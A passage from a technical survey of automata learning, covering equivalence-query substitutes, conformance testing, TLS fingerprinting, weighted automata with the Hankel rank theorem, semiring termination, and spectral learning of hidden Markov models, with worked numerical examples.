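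rounded up. Here ε is the error the learner is willing to accept and δ is the acceptable risk of ending with a larger one.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose that a hypothesis is wrong on a set of words with total probability greater than ε. One random word misses this set with probability less than 1 − ε, and q independent words all miss it with probability less than (1 − ε)^q, which is at most e^(−εq). With the number of words given above, this is at most δ/2^(i+1). The bounds for successive hypotheses are δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on, so the probability of accepting such a hypothesis is at most δ in total, however many hypotheses the learner tries.

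At ε = δ = 0.01, the first query takes 530 words, and each later one takes about 69 more than the one before. A learner that made 100 equivalence queries would test about 396,000 words in total.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the final automaton and the target disagree on words with total probability at most ε under D. This guarantee is the criterion of probably approximately correct learning. It does not apply to any particular word, or to words from a different distribution, so a tester who uses uniformly random words learns little about inputs that an attacker would choose. It also requires independent draws from D. Angluin later formalised the source of these draws as an oracle that takes no input and returns a random example.

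The lock shows that a learner can meet the guarantee and still miss the one word that matters. Let D be uniform over binary words of length 40. The learner first proposes the automaton that rejects everything and tests it on 530 random words. The chance that one of them is the secret is about one in two billion, so the learner almost certainly stops there with a one-state automaton. The guarantee holds because the automaton's error is 2^−40, but the automaton wrongly rejects the secret. A smaller ε doesn't help in practice, because the learner would need hundreds of billions of tests to have an even chance of finding the secret.

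Researchers use the same test on trained neural networks, and a related form of sampling to check learned probability distributions.

### Conformance testing

Instead of drawing words blindly, a tester can use the hypothesis to choose them. Engineers have used the W-method for this since the 1970s. It assumes that the target has at most e more states than the hypothesis, and builds every test word from three parts:

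1. a prefix that leads to a state of the hypothesis, with one prefix for each state;
2. any word of at most e + 1 letters;
3. a suffix from a set W that separates every pair of states of the hypothesis.

If the target and the hypothesis agree on all these words, and the assumption about e is true, they are equivalent. The first parts of the words reach as many different states in the target as the hypothesis has, because the suffixes in W distinguish them. The target has at most e other states, so each is within e letters of a state already reached. One more letter follows the transitions out of these states, and the suffixes test where they lead.

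If the hypothesis has h states, there are at most h × |W| × (1 + k + k² + … + k^(e+1)) test words. The correct automaton for the even-even language has four states, which the suffixes ε, a and b distinguish. The bound is therefore 36 test words for e = 0, 84 for e = 1, 180 for e = 2, and 49,140 for e = 10. With ten letters instead of two, each additional state multiplies the bound by about ten.

Conformance testing gives certainty if the bound on the extra states is right, whereas random testing gives only a small error. By Moore's argument, no finite number of tests can confirm that bound. Conformance testing is also impractical for the lock. The automaton that rejects everything has one state, so a test with small e tries all short words but never reaches length 40, while a test with large enough e tries up to 2^40 words. No better design could avoid this in general, because conformance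 tests consist of membership queries, which alone can't open the lock quickly.

In practice, people use methods that need fewer tests. The Wp-method checks each state only with the suffixes relevant to it, but the number of tests still grows exponentially with e. A randomised version visits each state, takes a random walk from there, and applies a separating suffix. It lacks the guarantee, but Kruger and colleagues describe it as very effective at finding differences with few queries.

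### Fingerprinting network software

Learned automata have helped find faults in real software. Fisman lists bank card protocols, smart card readers, botnet protocols and legacy software among the targets. Implementations of the same standard often react differently to unexpected messages, so an analyst can also use their automata to identify which implementation a device is running and then look up its known vulnerabilities.

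The usual method of fingerprinting assumes that the analyst has a model of every implementation. The analyst chooses input sequences that tell the models apart and runs them on the device. Kruger and colleagues tested this method with some of the models missing. They used 596 implementations of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. These implementations behave according to 22 different state machines with 6 to 14 states each. With one of the 22 models missing, the method misidentified 4.5% of the implementations. With half missing, it misidentified 45.9% and detected that there was no match in only 2.2% of cases.

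One could instead learn every implementation from scratch. With L# and randomised conformance testing, this took about 2.6 million interactions and produced a wrong model for 75.9% of the implementations. More thorough testing took 14.3 million interactions and still produced a wrong model for 32.6%, even though the machines have at most 14 states. L# with a perfect teacher would have learned them all correctly, so the errors come entirely from the substitute for the equivalence query.

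The researchers' own algorithm, INFERNAL, first looks for a known model that matches the device and runs a conformance test on the match. It learns a new model only if that fails, using the known ones as a guide to which states might exist. Starting with 11 of the 22 models, it misidentified 0.7% of the implementations and used 3.5 million interactions. Starting with 21, it misidentified none. With no models to start from, its error rate on TLS was still below 9%.

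Of the components compared, the conformance test mattered most. The Wp-method allowing two extra states produced almost no misidentifications but needed far more interactions. The randomised Wp-method made fewer mistakes than testing with purely random words, for about the same effort.

The researchers could count mistakes because they knew the true machines. For testing an unknown device, where this isn't possible, they suggest learning the same implementation several times with different random seeds, and doubling the number of random walks until all the runs produce the same model. This is sensible, but the runs could all miss the same lock and still agree.

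### Using what is already known about the system

Many real systems have a large number of inputs, most of which cause an error in most states. For example, a server in the middle of a handshake rejects everything except the next handshake message. If an error closes the connection, every later input also causes an error. L# makes queries to learn all of these errors. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026) changes L# to stop a query at the first error and shortens the conformance tests accordingly.

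Their toy version of TLS has four inputs: hello (h), key exchange (k), data (d) and close (c). One test set for it is kh, dh, ch, hhh, hkh, hdh and hch, which has 18 letters in total. Cutting each word after the first error that the hypothesis predicts leaves 11 letters. If the tester also has a reference automaton that specifies exactly which words lead to errors, only the test hk remains.

The gains were large on models of real components of lithography machines from the Dutch manufacturer ASML. The researchers counted every letter sent, including those in tests, added one for each query, and stopped a run when the total reached one million. With an exact reference, their algorithm learned the largest model, which has 115 states, with an average total of 8,368. Plain L# had found only 27 of the states when it reached the limit, and the version given only the information that errors persist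 had found 73.

However, the researchers extracted the exact reference from the model they were learning, and they say that nobody could realistically obtain one for the ASML or TLS systems. An exact reference is realistic for runtime monitors, another of their benchmarks, where a known model of the environment determines which observations are possible. For TLS, they wrote more cautious references by hand from the public standard. These rule out only words that certainly cause errors, but they still made learning more efficient on every model. References that ChatGPT-5 wrote from the standard, or that a program inferred from random logs, usually made little difference.

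An incorrect reference can cause an algorithm to learn the wrong machine. After the researchers redirected four transitions in the exact TLS references, this happened in 55.6% of runs of the algorithm that assumes a reference rules out only errors. The algorithm that relies fully on the reference failed in every run. It also failed every time with the cautious handwritten references, which were correct but incomplete. A third algorithm uses the reference only as a hint about which states to look for, so its guarantee does not depend on the reference's quality.

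Knowing how a system is built can also help. If a system consists of three components with 20 states each, their combination can have 8,000 states, but someone who can query the components separately has to learn only 60. Fujinami and colleagues study this for companies that assemble products from other firms' parts. These parts often do more than the product needs. In one of their benchmarks, a component supports many modes of a protocol, but the system uses only one. Their algorithm combines the current hypotheses for all the components, works out which inputs each component can receive in the system, and skips the rest.

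### Teachers that cannot answer every query

In some applications, even a membership query may have no answer. Laumen and colleagues give the example of an online shop that crashes when a customer adds an item to the cart twice and then removes it. A DFA that accepts exactly the action sequences that cause the crash needs 20 states, and much of it deals with logging in and out. A far smaller DFA is enough if it only has to classify valid sequences correctly. The learner then has to find any small DFA that accepts all the words in one set and rejects all the words in another, and the teacher answers "don't care" for all other words.

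This brings back the gaps that make learning from given lists hard, and finding the smallest such DFA is again NP-hard. Recent algorithms search with a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a large set of logical constraints.

Laumen and colleagues adapted L# in this way. In their example, the automaton must accept the even-even language and reject all words of odd length, but may accept or reject words such as ab. Their learner finds a two-state automaton that tracks only whether the length is even, whereas an automaton for exactly the even-even language needs four states. They tested the algorithm on 1,900 problems based on random DFAs with 4 to 23 states. It solved 1,805 of them, each within 200 seconds, while an earlier algorithm based on L* solved 1,073. On one industrial bug description, it took 75 seconds, while another earlier method had taken more than five hours, but it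 was slower on one of the others. The worst-case number of queries is exponential, and the solver took over 95% of the running time on most of the random problems.

Stan and colleagues let the teacher give partial information when it can't answer a membership query. They use this to prove that a system with any number of processes never reaches a bad configuration. For the proof, it is enough to find a regular set of configurations that contains all the initial ones, contains none of the bad ones, and is closed under the system's steps. Several sets may qualify, so the teacher often can't say whether a given configuration belongs. But if the system can get from configuration u to configuration v, every valid set that contains u must also contain v. The teacher gives the learner these implications, and the learner adds them to the solver's constraints.

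This algorithm solved 98% of the problems without implications in an average of 6 seconds, while the L*-based method that Laumen and colleagues had also compared against solved 96% in 24 seconds. In their tests, it had solved only 56%. Both groups drew on the same collection of problems but used different set-ups and time limits, so their success rates can't be compared.

With implications, the learner solved 23 of 28 verification problems. It solved 17 when the teacher instead turned every "don't know" into "no", and 18 when the teacher turned them into "yes". On the 13 problems that all three versions solved, turning "don't know" into "yes" was slightly more efficient.

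Rivest and Schapire's binary search can also fail when answers are missing, because the midpoint may have no answer. Stan and colleagues instead look for an interval whose two ends have known and different answers, and add all the suffixes in between. This can take on the order of m queries rather than log m, but on the same 13 problems the learner needed an average of 203 membership queries with this method, compared with 734 when it added every suffix of each counterexample.

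## Hankel matrices and weighted automata

L* needs a table with finitely many different rows. When the entries are numbers, even a function as simple as the number of a's in a word over {a, b} can violate this condition. For any suffix, the total is one higher after the prefix aaaaa than after aaaa, so prefixes with different numbers of a's have different rows. A learner that groups equal rows can never finish this table.

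However, each row is a weighted sum of the rows of ε and a. A learner can find such relations with linear algebra, and weighted automata use them.

### Automata that compute numbers

A weighted automaton (also called a "multiplicity automaton") with r states consists of a row vector α of r initial weights, a column vector β of r final weights, and an r × r matrix A_a for each letter a. Its value on a word is the product of α, the matrices of the word's letters in order, and β. For example, its value on abb is αA_aA_bA_bβ. Below, A_w is the product of the matrices for the letters of w in order, and A_ε is the identity matrix.

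Equivalently, the automaton's value on a word is the sum of the weights of all paths that read the word. A path's weight is the product of the initial weight of its first state, the weights of its transitions and the final weight of its last state. The weight of the transition from state p to state q on the letter a is the entry of A_a in row p and column q.

A weighted automaton with two states can count the a's in a word. It starts in state 1 and must end in state 2. It can stay in its current state on either letter, and it can also move from state 1 to state 2 on an a. All these weights are 1 and all others are 0. Each path that ends in state 2 moves there on a particular a, so there is exactly one such path for each a in the word. In matrix form, α = (1, 0), A_a = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], A_b is the identity, and β = (0, 1)ᵀ.

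A DFA is a special case in which every row of every matrix contains a single 1 and the final weights are 1 for accepting states and 0 for the rest. If the weights are suitable probabilities, the automaton computes the probability of each word, as a hidden Markov model does.

### The rank theorem

The Hankel matrix of a function f is the infinite table whose entry in row u and column v is f(uv). For a language, it is the table of 0s and 1s that L* explores. One corner of the matrix for the letter-counting function looks like this:

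| Prefix | ε | a | b | aa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| a | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| aa | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The rows of ε and a differ by 1 in every column, so the row of a prefix with j a's is (1 − j) times the row of ε plus j times the row of a. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. This matrix therefore has rank 2, even though it has infinitely many different rows.

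Jack Carlyle and Azaria Paz in 1971 and Michel Fliess in 1974 showed that a weighted automaton computes f if and only if the Hankel matrix of f has finite rank, and that the smallest such automaton has as many states as the rank. The weights must come from a field, which is a number system, such as the real numbers, where you can add, subtract, multiply and divide by anything except zero. Balle and Mohri's *Learning Weighted Automata* gives a full proof using columns. The version below uses rows.

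If a weighted automaton with r states computes f, then f(uv) = (αA_u)(A_vβ), where αA_u and A_vβ are vectors of r numbers that depend only on u and only on v, respectively. Every row of the Hankel matrix is therefore a weighted sum of the same r rows, where the row for state q contains the values the automaton would compute if it started in q with weight 1. The rank of the matrix is at most r, so no weighted automaton for f can have fewer states than the rank.

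Conversely, suppose that the rank is r. Choose prefixes u₁, …, u_r whose rows form a basis, which means that every other row is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. These prefixes become the states:

- α contains the coefficients that express the row of ε in the basis.
- The i-th row of A_a contains the coefficients that express the row of u_i followed by a.
- β contains the values f(u₁), …, f(u_r).

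It remains to show that αA_w contains the coefficients that express the row of w in the basis. This holds for ε by definition. Suppose it holds for w, and let c₁, …, c_r be the coefficients. The entry of row wa in column v equals the entry of row w in column av, because both are f(wav). The row of wa is therefore the sum of the rows of u₁a, …, u_ra with the same coefficients c₁, …, c_r. Expressing each of these rows in the basis multiplies the vector of coefficients by A_a, which gives αA_wA_a. In column ε, the row of w has the entry f(w) and the weighted sum of basis rows has the entry αA_wβ, so αA_wβ = f(w).

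L* uses the same step when it moves a letter from the suffix to the prefix. But a DFA state represents a single row, while the state of a weighted automaton is a point in the span of the basis rows.

A weighted automaton can be much smaller than a DFA for the same language. For the words over {a, b} whose second-to-last letter is b, the minimal DFA has four states. The row of bb in the Hankel matrix equals the row of ab plus the row of ba minus the row of aa, so the matrix has rank 3 and a weighted automaton needs only three states. For the words whose 20th-to-last letter is b, the minimal DFA has 2^20 states, while the minimal weighted automaton has 21.

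Even weighted automata cannot compute the language of words made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, because its Hankel matrix has infinite rank. The rows for a, aa, aaa and so on each have a single 1 among the columns for b, bb, bbb and so on, always in a different column.

### Reading the automaton off a finite corner

A finite block with the same rank as the whole matrix is enough to build the automaton. Let H be the block for the chosen prefixes and suffixes, and let H_a be the block with the letter a inserted between each prefix and suffix. The transition matrix A_a must satisfy A_aH = H_a, so if H is square and invertible, A_a = H_aH⁻¹.

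For the letter-counting function, take ε and a both as prefixes and as suffixes:

- H = [[0, 1], [1, 2]], with inverse [[−2, 1], [1, 0]].
- H_a = [[1, 2], [2, 3]], so A_a = [[0, 1], [−1, 2]].
- H_b = H, because inserting a b doesn't change the count, so A_b is the identity.
- α = (1, 0), because ε is the first prefix, and β has the entries f(ε) = 0 and f(a) = 1.

On the string aa, the vector α = (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) after the first a and (−1, 2) after the second. Multiplying the final vector by β gives 2, the correct count. After j a's the vector is (1 − j, j), whose entries are the coefficients found above.

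This automaton is equivalent to the two-state counter described earlier, although it looks different and has a negative weight, because a change of basis turns one into the other. Balle and Mohri prove that any two smallest automata for the same function are related in this way.

They also show that for a matrix of rank r, the prefixes and suffixes shorter than r letters are always enough. A learner that knew r could therefore query every word of up to 2r − 1 letters and skip equivalence queries. But the number of such words grows exponentially with r. This is hard to avoid, since the combination lock has rank only m + 1 for a secret word of length m.

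### From equal rows to the span of rows

In query learning of weighted automata, a membership query returns the number f(w), and equivalence queries work as before. A teacher that has a weighted automaton for f can answer equivalence queries efficiently by constructing an automaton for the difference between f and the hypothesis, then minimising it. The hypothesis is correct exactly when the minimised automaton has no states. Minimisation takes on the order of kn³ arithmetic operations for an automaton with n states and an alphabet of k letters.

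Francesco Bergadano and Stefano Varricchio published a polynomial-time algorithm in 1996, after a conference version in 1994. It uses the same loop as L*, but with a different test for whether a row is new. A table is closed if every lower row is a weighted sum of the upper rows. If a lower row is not, the learner moves it up. This keeps the upper rows linearly independent, so each lower row has only one set of coefficients, and the learner doesn't need a separate consistency check.

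To process a counterexample w, the learner finds the longest prefix u of w that is already an upper prefix. It writes w as uav, where a is a single letter, and adds v and all its suffixes as columns. At least one lower row must then fall outside the span. Otherwise, the old coefficients would still be the only solution, and the hypothesis would not change. But uav is now an entry of the table, and as in L*, the hypothesis built from a closed table agrees with all its entries, so the hypothesis would be right about w, which is a contradiction.

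Each counterexample raises the rank of the table by at least one, so the learner receives at most r of them. The final table has r upper rows and at most 1 + rm columns, where m is the length of the longest counterexample, so the learner makes on the order of kr²m membership queries.

*Learning functions represented as multiplicity automata* (Beimel, Bergadano and colleagues, 2000) presented a simpler algorithm that makes fewer queries. It adds one row and one column to H per counterexample, so H stays square and invertible. The lecture note *Exactly Learning Weighted Automata over a Field* gives a short proof based on what the hypothesis predicts as it reads a word. After reading a prefix w, the hypothesis has the vector αA_w. Multiplying this vector by H gives a predicted row for w, which the learner can check with one membership query per column.

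The prediction is correct for the empty prefix ε but wrong for the whole counterexample, since the column ε contains the value on which the hypothesis and f disagree. The counterexample therefore has a prefix w, followed by a letter a, such that the prediction is correct for w but wrong for wa in some column y. The learner adds the row w and the column ay.

The rank rises because the new row is independent of the old ones. If it were a weighted sum of them, the old columns would determine the coefficients uniquely as αA_w. In the new column, these coefficients give the prediction for wa in column y, which is known to be wrong.

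For example, suppose f maps each word to the square of its number of a's. The learner in *Angluin's style learning for weighted automata* (Fijalkow, 2018) first asks whether f is zero everywhere. Suppose the teacher returns the counterexample a, where f is 1. Since f(ε) = 0, using ε and a as both prefixes and suffixes gives the invertible block H = [[0, 1], [1, 4]]. With H_a = [[1, 4], [4, 9]], the learner gets A_a = [[0, 1], [−7, 4]]. This hypothesis is correct for up to three a's, but its value on aaaa is 8 instead of 16.

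| Prefix of the counterexample | Vector | Predicted row (columns ε, a) | True row |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | (1, 0) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| a | (0, 1) | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| aa | (−7, 4) | 4, 9 | 4, 9 |
| aaa | (−28, 9) | 9, 8 | 9, 16 |

The prediction first fails at aaa, in the column a, so the learner adds the row aa and the column aa. The new block, [[0, 1, 4], [1, 4, 9], [4, 9, 16]], has rank 3, and the next hypothesis is correct.

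Binary search finds the point of failure in about log₂ m steps, each taking at most r queries. Filling the final table takes (k + 1)r² queries, so the total is of order (k + log m)r². For 10 letters, rank 100 and counterexamples of length 1,000, the bound is about 210,000 membership queries, compared with 110 million for the 1996 algorithm. *On Optimal Learning Algorithms for Multiplicity Automata* (Bisht, Bshouty and Mazzawi, 2006) proves a tight bound on the number of equivalence queries and a bound on membership queries that is tight up to a logarithmic factor.

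An invertible block doesn't guarantee that a hypothesis agrees with its table. Fijalkow gives an example over a one-letter alphabet, where f is 1 on words of length 0, 2 and 5 and 0 on the other short words. With the prefixes ε and aaa and the suffixes ε and aa, H is invertible but H_a contains only zeros. The hypothesis is therefore 0 on every non-empty word, but the table contains a 1 for aa. The proof for the 2000 algorithm avoids this problem because it uses only the predictions along the counterexample.

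Both algorithms require exact entries. Even small random errors usually make the matrix full rank, so learners that estimate the entries use singular value decomposition to find a nearby matrix of low rank. The idea of a basis of rows also applies to tables of conditional probabilities, which are closer to what a language model outputs.

### Other functions that become learnable

The algorithms can learn any class of functions whose Hankel matrices have small rank, even if the functions are not defined in terms of automata. Beimel and colleagues used this to learn several kinds of logical formula. Each assignment of values to a formula's d true-or-false variables can be encoded as a binary word of length d.

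A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an "or" of terms, where each term is an "and" of variables and negated variables. A chain of d + 1 states can check a single term by reading the values of the d variables one at a time. Placing the automata for t terms side by side gives an automaton with t(d + 1) states that counts how many terms are true. If no assignment makes two terms true, this count is always 0 or 1 and equals the value of the formula. Such formulas, called disjoint DNF, are therefore learnable in polynomial time.

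The method also works if an assignment can make at most a fixed number of terms true. If the limit is two, for example, the number g of true terms is 0, 1 or 2, and g(3 − g)/2 is 0 when g is 0 and 1 otherwise. An automaton can compute this product by using pairs of states, which roughly squares the number of states. A higher limit increases the exponent, but the size remains polynomial for any constant limit.

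For an "exclusive or" of terms, the learner can work in the field with elements 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0, because adding the terms in this field gives the value of the formula. Other learnable classes include polynomials over finite fields and certain unions of boxes in high-dimensional grids. In each case, the learner's hypothesis is a weighted automaton, not a formula of the original kind.

Beimel and colleagues also found that some DNF formulas need weighted automata with more than polynomially many states. This can happen as soon as the number of terms grows faster than the logarithm of the number of variables, so the method cannot settle whether general DNF formulas are learnable.

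### Weights without subtraction

Weights often come from a semiring, which has addition and multiplication but may lack subtraction and division. The natural numbers form a semiring, and so do the real numbers with −∞ under "max-plus" arithmetic, where the maximum replaces addition and ordinary addition replaces multiplication. Max-plus automata can model costs or running times.

Over the natural numbers, the learner runs forever even on the letter-counting function. In the columns ε and a, the rows of ε, a and aa are (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3). Over the real numbers, the third row is twice the second minus the first. Without subtraction, the learner can't express it this way and adds aa to the upper part. The same happens with the next row, (3, 4). In all these rows, the second entry exceeds the first by 1. A weighted sum of rows keeps this difference only if the coefficients add up to 1,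 so with natural-number coefficients the sum is just one of the rows. The learner therefore keeps adding rows and never reaches another equivalence query.

Yet the first two-state counter above uses only the weights 0 and 1, so an automaton over the natural numbers exists. Its second state has the value 1 on every suffix, but no row of the Hankel matrix is constant. Over the real numbers, the learner can obtain the constant row by subtracting the row of ε from the row of a. This subtraction isn't possible over the natural numbers, so no finite set of rows generates the others.

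*Feasibility of Learning Weighted Automata on a Semiring* (Daviaud and Johnson, 2023) explains the problem in general. One direction of the rank theorem holds over any semiring, since a weighted automaton for f still gives a finite set of row vectors that generates the whole table. But these vectors need not be rows of the table themselves, and membership queries reveal only rows of the table. Daviaud and Johnson call a function "weakly guessable" if finitely many of its own rows generate all the others. If a function isn't weakly guessable, every hypothesis an L*-style learner can build is wrong. Even when a suitable set of rows exists, the learner may be unable to find the right coefficients from finitely many columns. It is also possible for finitely many rows to generate the table when no finite set of columns does.

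One max-plus example is an automaton that computes the length of the longest block of consecutive a's. In max-plus arithmetic, a weighted sum of rows adds a constant to each row and takes the maximum in every column. None of these constants can be positive, because the sum would then be too large for suffixes that contain very long blocks. In the column ε, the sum therefore can't exceed the length of the longest block in the chosen prefixes. A prefix with a longer block always needs a new row, so this function isn't weakly guessable.

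Max-plus automata pose another problem because no algorithm can decide in general whether two of them are equivalent. *Learning Weighted Finite Automata over the Max-Plus Semiring and its Termination* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2024) still presents a learner that terminates if the target's weights are rational numbers, which excludes −∞, and the method for solving the equations always returns the largest solution when one exists.

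"General semiring conditions for weighted L*, termination" (Bertram, Luckhardt and Silva, 2026) gives the clearest account of where the method works. A learner terminates if it can enlarge its table only finitely often. Over a field, the finite rank of the Hankel matrix guarantees this. The Noetherian condition is a weaker guarantee. It requires that within anything generated by finitely many elements, a growing sequence of spans must eventually stop growing. Each row the learner moves to the upper part of the table enlarges the span of the rows, and Bertram and colleagues showed that the new columns from each counterexample enlarge the span of the columns. Under the Noetherian condition, both kinds of enlargement must eventually stop.

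The proof also covers semirings in which every finite set of weights lies in a Noetherian subsemiring, including all commutative rings. The learner therefore terminates over any commutative ring in which it can solve linear equations. Finite semirings also qualify, even without subtraction. The theorem doesn't bound the running time or the number of states.

Better guarantees exist for particular rings. For integer weights, a learner can close the table over the rational numbers and then try to convert the result into an integer automaton. If the conversion fails, it yields a counterexample. The method takes polynomial time and produces a smallest automaton. It doesn't work for the natural numbers, because some functions with natural-number values have an automaton with integer weights but none with natural-number weights.

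Another option is to learn only deterministic weighted automata, which have at most one path for each word and which researchers also extract from language models. Pasti, Karagöz and colleagues (2024), in *An L* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages*, treat two prefixes as the same state if their rows are equal up to a constant factor. Their method needs division but not subtraction, and it finds a smallest deterministic automaton. Not every weighted automaton has a deterministic equivalent. For example, the automaton for the letter-counting function has none over the real numbers, because no two different rows of the function are multiples of each other.

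Bertram and colleagues dropped the need for division as well. Their deterministic learner terminates over every commutative semiring in which it can solve the equations, provided that a deterministic automaton for the function exists. If the smallest such automaton has n states, the learner may return one with a state for every word shorter than n letters, which is 1,023 states for a two-letter alphabet and n = 10. Bertram and colleagues conclude that a new algorithm will be needed to learn larger classes of functions over the natural numbers, including functions that have no deterministic automaton, such as the letter count.

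## Spectral learning from estimated values

If f(w) is the probability of the word w and a learner can't look it up, the learner has to estimate it from how often w occurs in a sample. The algorithms for weighted automata need exact values, so with such estimates they would keep adding states that represent only noise.

A spectral learner instead fills one large table with estimates, identifies the part that is too large to be noise, and builds the automaton from that part.

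### Singular values

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix H as a product UΣVᵀ. U and V each have perpendicular columns of length 1. Σ is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries, called the singular values, are non-negative and in decreasing order. The rank of H is the number of non-zero singular values. If one keeps the r largest singular values and sets the others to zero, the product becomes the rank-r matrix closest to H, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries.

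For the function that counts the a's in a word, the table on the prefixes and suffixes ε, a and aa is [[0, 1, 2], [1, 2, 3], [2, 3, 4]]. Its singular values are about 6.87, 0.87 and 0, so the rank is 2.

Now suppose the learner's estimates are 3.9 for aaaa, 4.9 for aaaaa, and exact for all shorter words. The last entry of the table becomes 3.9, and the singular values become 6.81, 0.90 and 0.02, so the rank is now 3. But an error in a matrix can move each singular value by at most the largest singular value of the error, which is 0.1 here. An error of this size can turn a 0 into 0.02 but not into 0.90, so the learner should keep two singular values and drop the third.

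Dropping it gives this table:

| Prefix | ε | a | aa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.003 | 0.994 | 2.003 |
| a | 0.994 | 2.011 | 2.995 |
| aa | 2.003 | 2.995 | 3.903 |

No entry has changed by more than about 0.011. (The result is no longer quite a Hankel matrix, because the cells that belong to the word aa now contain two different numbers.)

### The recovery formulas

Balle, Carreras and colleagues (2013), in *Spectral learning of weighted automata*, derive the automaton from the truncated table. Let V contain only the first r columns, let H_a again be the table with the letter a inserted between prefix and suffix, let h_P be the column of values f(u) for the chosen prefixes, and let h_S be the row of values f(v) for the chosen suffixes. Then

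- α = h_S V
- β = (HV)⁺ h_P
- A_a = (HV)⁺ H_a V, and likewise for every other letter.

The symbol ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which replaces the inverse for matrices that aren't square.

The formulas come from comparing two factorizations of the table. An automaton factors it into the vectors αA_u for the prefixes and A_vβ for the suffixes, as in the proof of the rank theorem. The truncated SVD factors it into HV, with r numbers per prefix, and Vᵀ, with r numbers per suffix. If these are the vectors of some automaton, then f(uav) = (αA_u)A_a(A_vβ) gives H_a = (HV)A_aVᵀ. Multiplying both sides by (HV)⁺ on the left and V on the right isolates A_a.

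With exact entries, the letter-counting table gives A_a = [[1.39, −0.14], [1.09, 0.61]], which is the two-state counter in yet another basis. With the noisy estimates, a great deal depends on whether the learner truncates:

| Number of a's | Keeping all three singular values | Keeping two |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| 10 | −16.0 | 9.6 |

The three-state automaton reproduces every estimate exactly, including the wrong ones. Computing it involves dividing by the smallest singular value, 0.02, so the error in the estimates becomes a component of the automaton, and each additional letter a in a word multiplies that component by roughly −3. The two-state automaton fits the estimates slightly less well but is far more accurate on long words.

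In this example, the gap between 0.90 and 0.02 is obvious. In real tables, the singular values often shrink gradually, so there is no clear place to cut them off. Balle and colleagues say that people usually choose the number of states by trying several and testing each on held-out data.

The formulas work just as well if a program computes the entries. For instance, *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a one-layer transformer.

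### What to count

A sample of whole words often gives poor estimates. Balle and colleagues used about 40,000 English sentences, each converted to a sequence of about 24 part-of-speech tags. Few sequences that long occur twice, so their probabilities are hard to estimate from their frequencies. Short sequences of tags, however, occur often within the sentences.

It doesn't matter much which of these the learner counts. Let f(x) be the probability that the whole word is x, and let A be the sum of all the letter matrices. Summing f over all words that start with x replaces β by (I + A + A² + …)β, which equals (I − A)⁻¹β, and gives the probability that a word starts with x. Summing over everything that could come before x as well changes α in the same way and gives the expected number of times x occurs in a random word. All three functions have the same letter matrices and, apart from degenerate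 cases, the same rank. A learner can therefore count substrings, recover an automaton for the expected counts, and convert it into one for the probabilities.

### Hidden Markov models from three symbols at a time

A hidden Markov model (HMM) has m hidden states. At each step it emits one of n symbols, with probabilities that depend on the current state, and then moves at random to its next state. The standard way to fit an HMM to data is the Baum-Welch algorithm, which starts from a guessed model, uses it to infer which states probably produced the data, adjusts the model, and repeats. The algorithm can settle on a bad model that no small adjustment improves.

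Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2008), in *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models*, gave a method that needs no initial guess, with a proof that it works under stated conditions. The learner estimates only the probabilities of the first three symbols x₁, x₂, x₃:

- the vector P₁, with the probability of each symbol as x₁
- the matrix P₂,₁, with the probability of each pair, where the column is x₁ and the row is x₂
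- one matrix P₃,ₓ,₁ for each symbol x, with the probability of each triple that has x in the middle.

Up to transposition, P₂,₁ is the Hankel block whose prefixes and suffixes are single symbols, and P₃,ₓ,₁ is the same block with x inserted. The learner computes the SVD of P₂,₁, puts the first m columns of its left factor into U, and sets

- b₁ = UᵀP₁
- b_∞ = (P₂,₁ᵀU)⁺P₁
- Bₓ = (UᵀP₃,ₓ,₁)(UᵀP₂,₁)⁺.

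The estimated probability of a sequence is b_∞ᵀ times the matrices of its symbols times b₁, with the first symbol's matrix on the right because the states are column vectors.

Let O be the n × m matrix of emission probabilities and T the m × m matrix of transition probabilities. Let Aₓ be the matrix whose (i, j) entry is the probability of emitting x in state j and then moving to state i. With exact inputs, Hsu and colleagues prove that Bₓ = (UᵀO)Aₓ(UᵀO)⁻¹. When several such matrices are multiplied, the adjacent factors (UᵀO)⁻¹ and UᵀO cancel, so the learner can compute the correct probabilities without finding O or T.

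To predict the next symbol, the learner keeps a vector b. After each symbol x, it multiplies b by Bₓ and rescales the result. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), which studies how language models predict the output of HMMs, splits this update into a step that uses triples followed by a step that uses pairs.

The proof requires that every state has a positive probability of being the initial one, and that O and T both have rank m. O has a lower rank if the emission probabilities of one state are a mixture of those of other states, since the learner could then confuse the state with the mixture. Some condition of this kind is necessary, because learning HMMs in general is hard under cryptographic assumptions. The rank condition rules out the known hard cases, such as HMMs that encode noisy parity, but also some that are not hard, such as those where two states emit symbols with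 the same probabilities but move to different states afterwards. For these, Hsu and colleagues suggest filling the tables with pairs of symbols instead of single ones.

### Where the idea came from

Both halves of this method come from earlier work. Writing probabilities as products of matrices goes back to Schützenberger, Carlyle and Paz, and Fliess, who worked on weighted automata. Jaeger (2000), in *Observable Operator Models for Discrete Stochastic Time Series*, turned it into a theory of random processes. An observable operator model has one matrix per symbol, like an HMM, but the entries of these matrices may be negative. Jaeger showed that these models cover strictly more processes than HMMs do, and gave a learning algorithm that needs no iteration. According to Hsu and colleagues, however, that algorithm needed certain "characteristic events" as input, which amounts to some knowledge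 of how the hidden states relate to the symbols. They removed this requirement by using the SVD, an idea they took from control theory, where engineers use it to find the hidden state of a linear system from correlations between past and future.

Bailly, Denis and Ralaivola independently developed much the same method and published it in 2009. Their paper, *Grammatical Inference as a Principal Component Analysis Problem*, covers every probability distribution over words that a weighted automaton can compute, not only those of HMMs. But its guarantee is weaker because, as Balle and colleagues explain, it limits the error on each word, while the theorem for HMMs limits the sum of the errors over all words of a given length.

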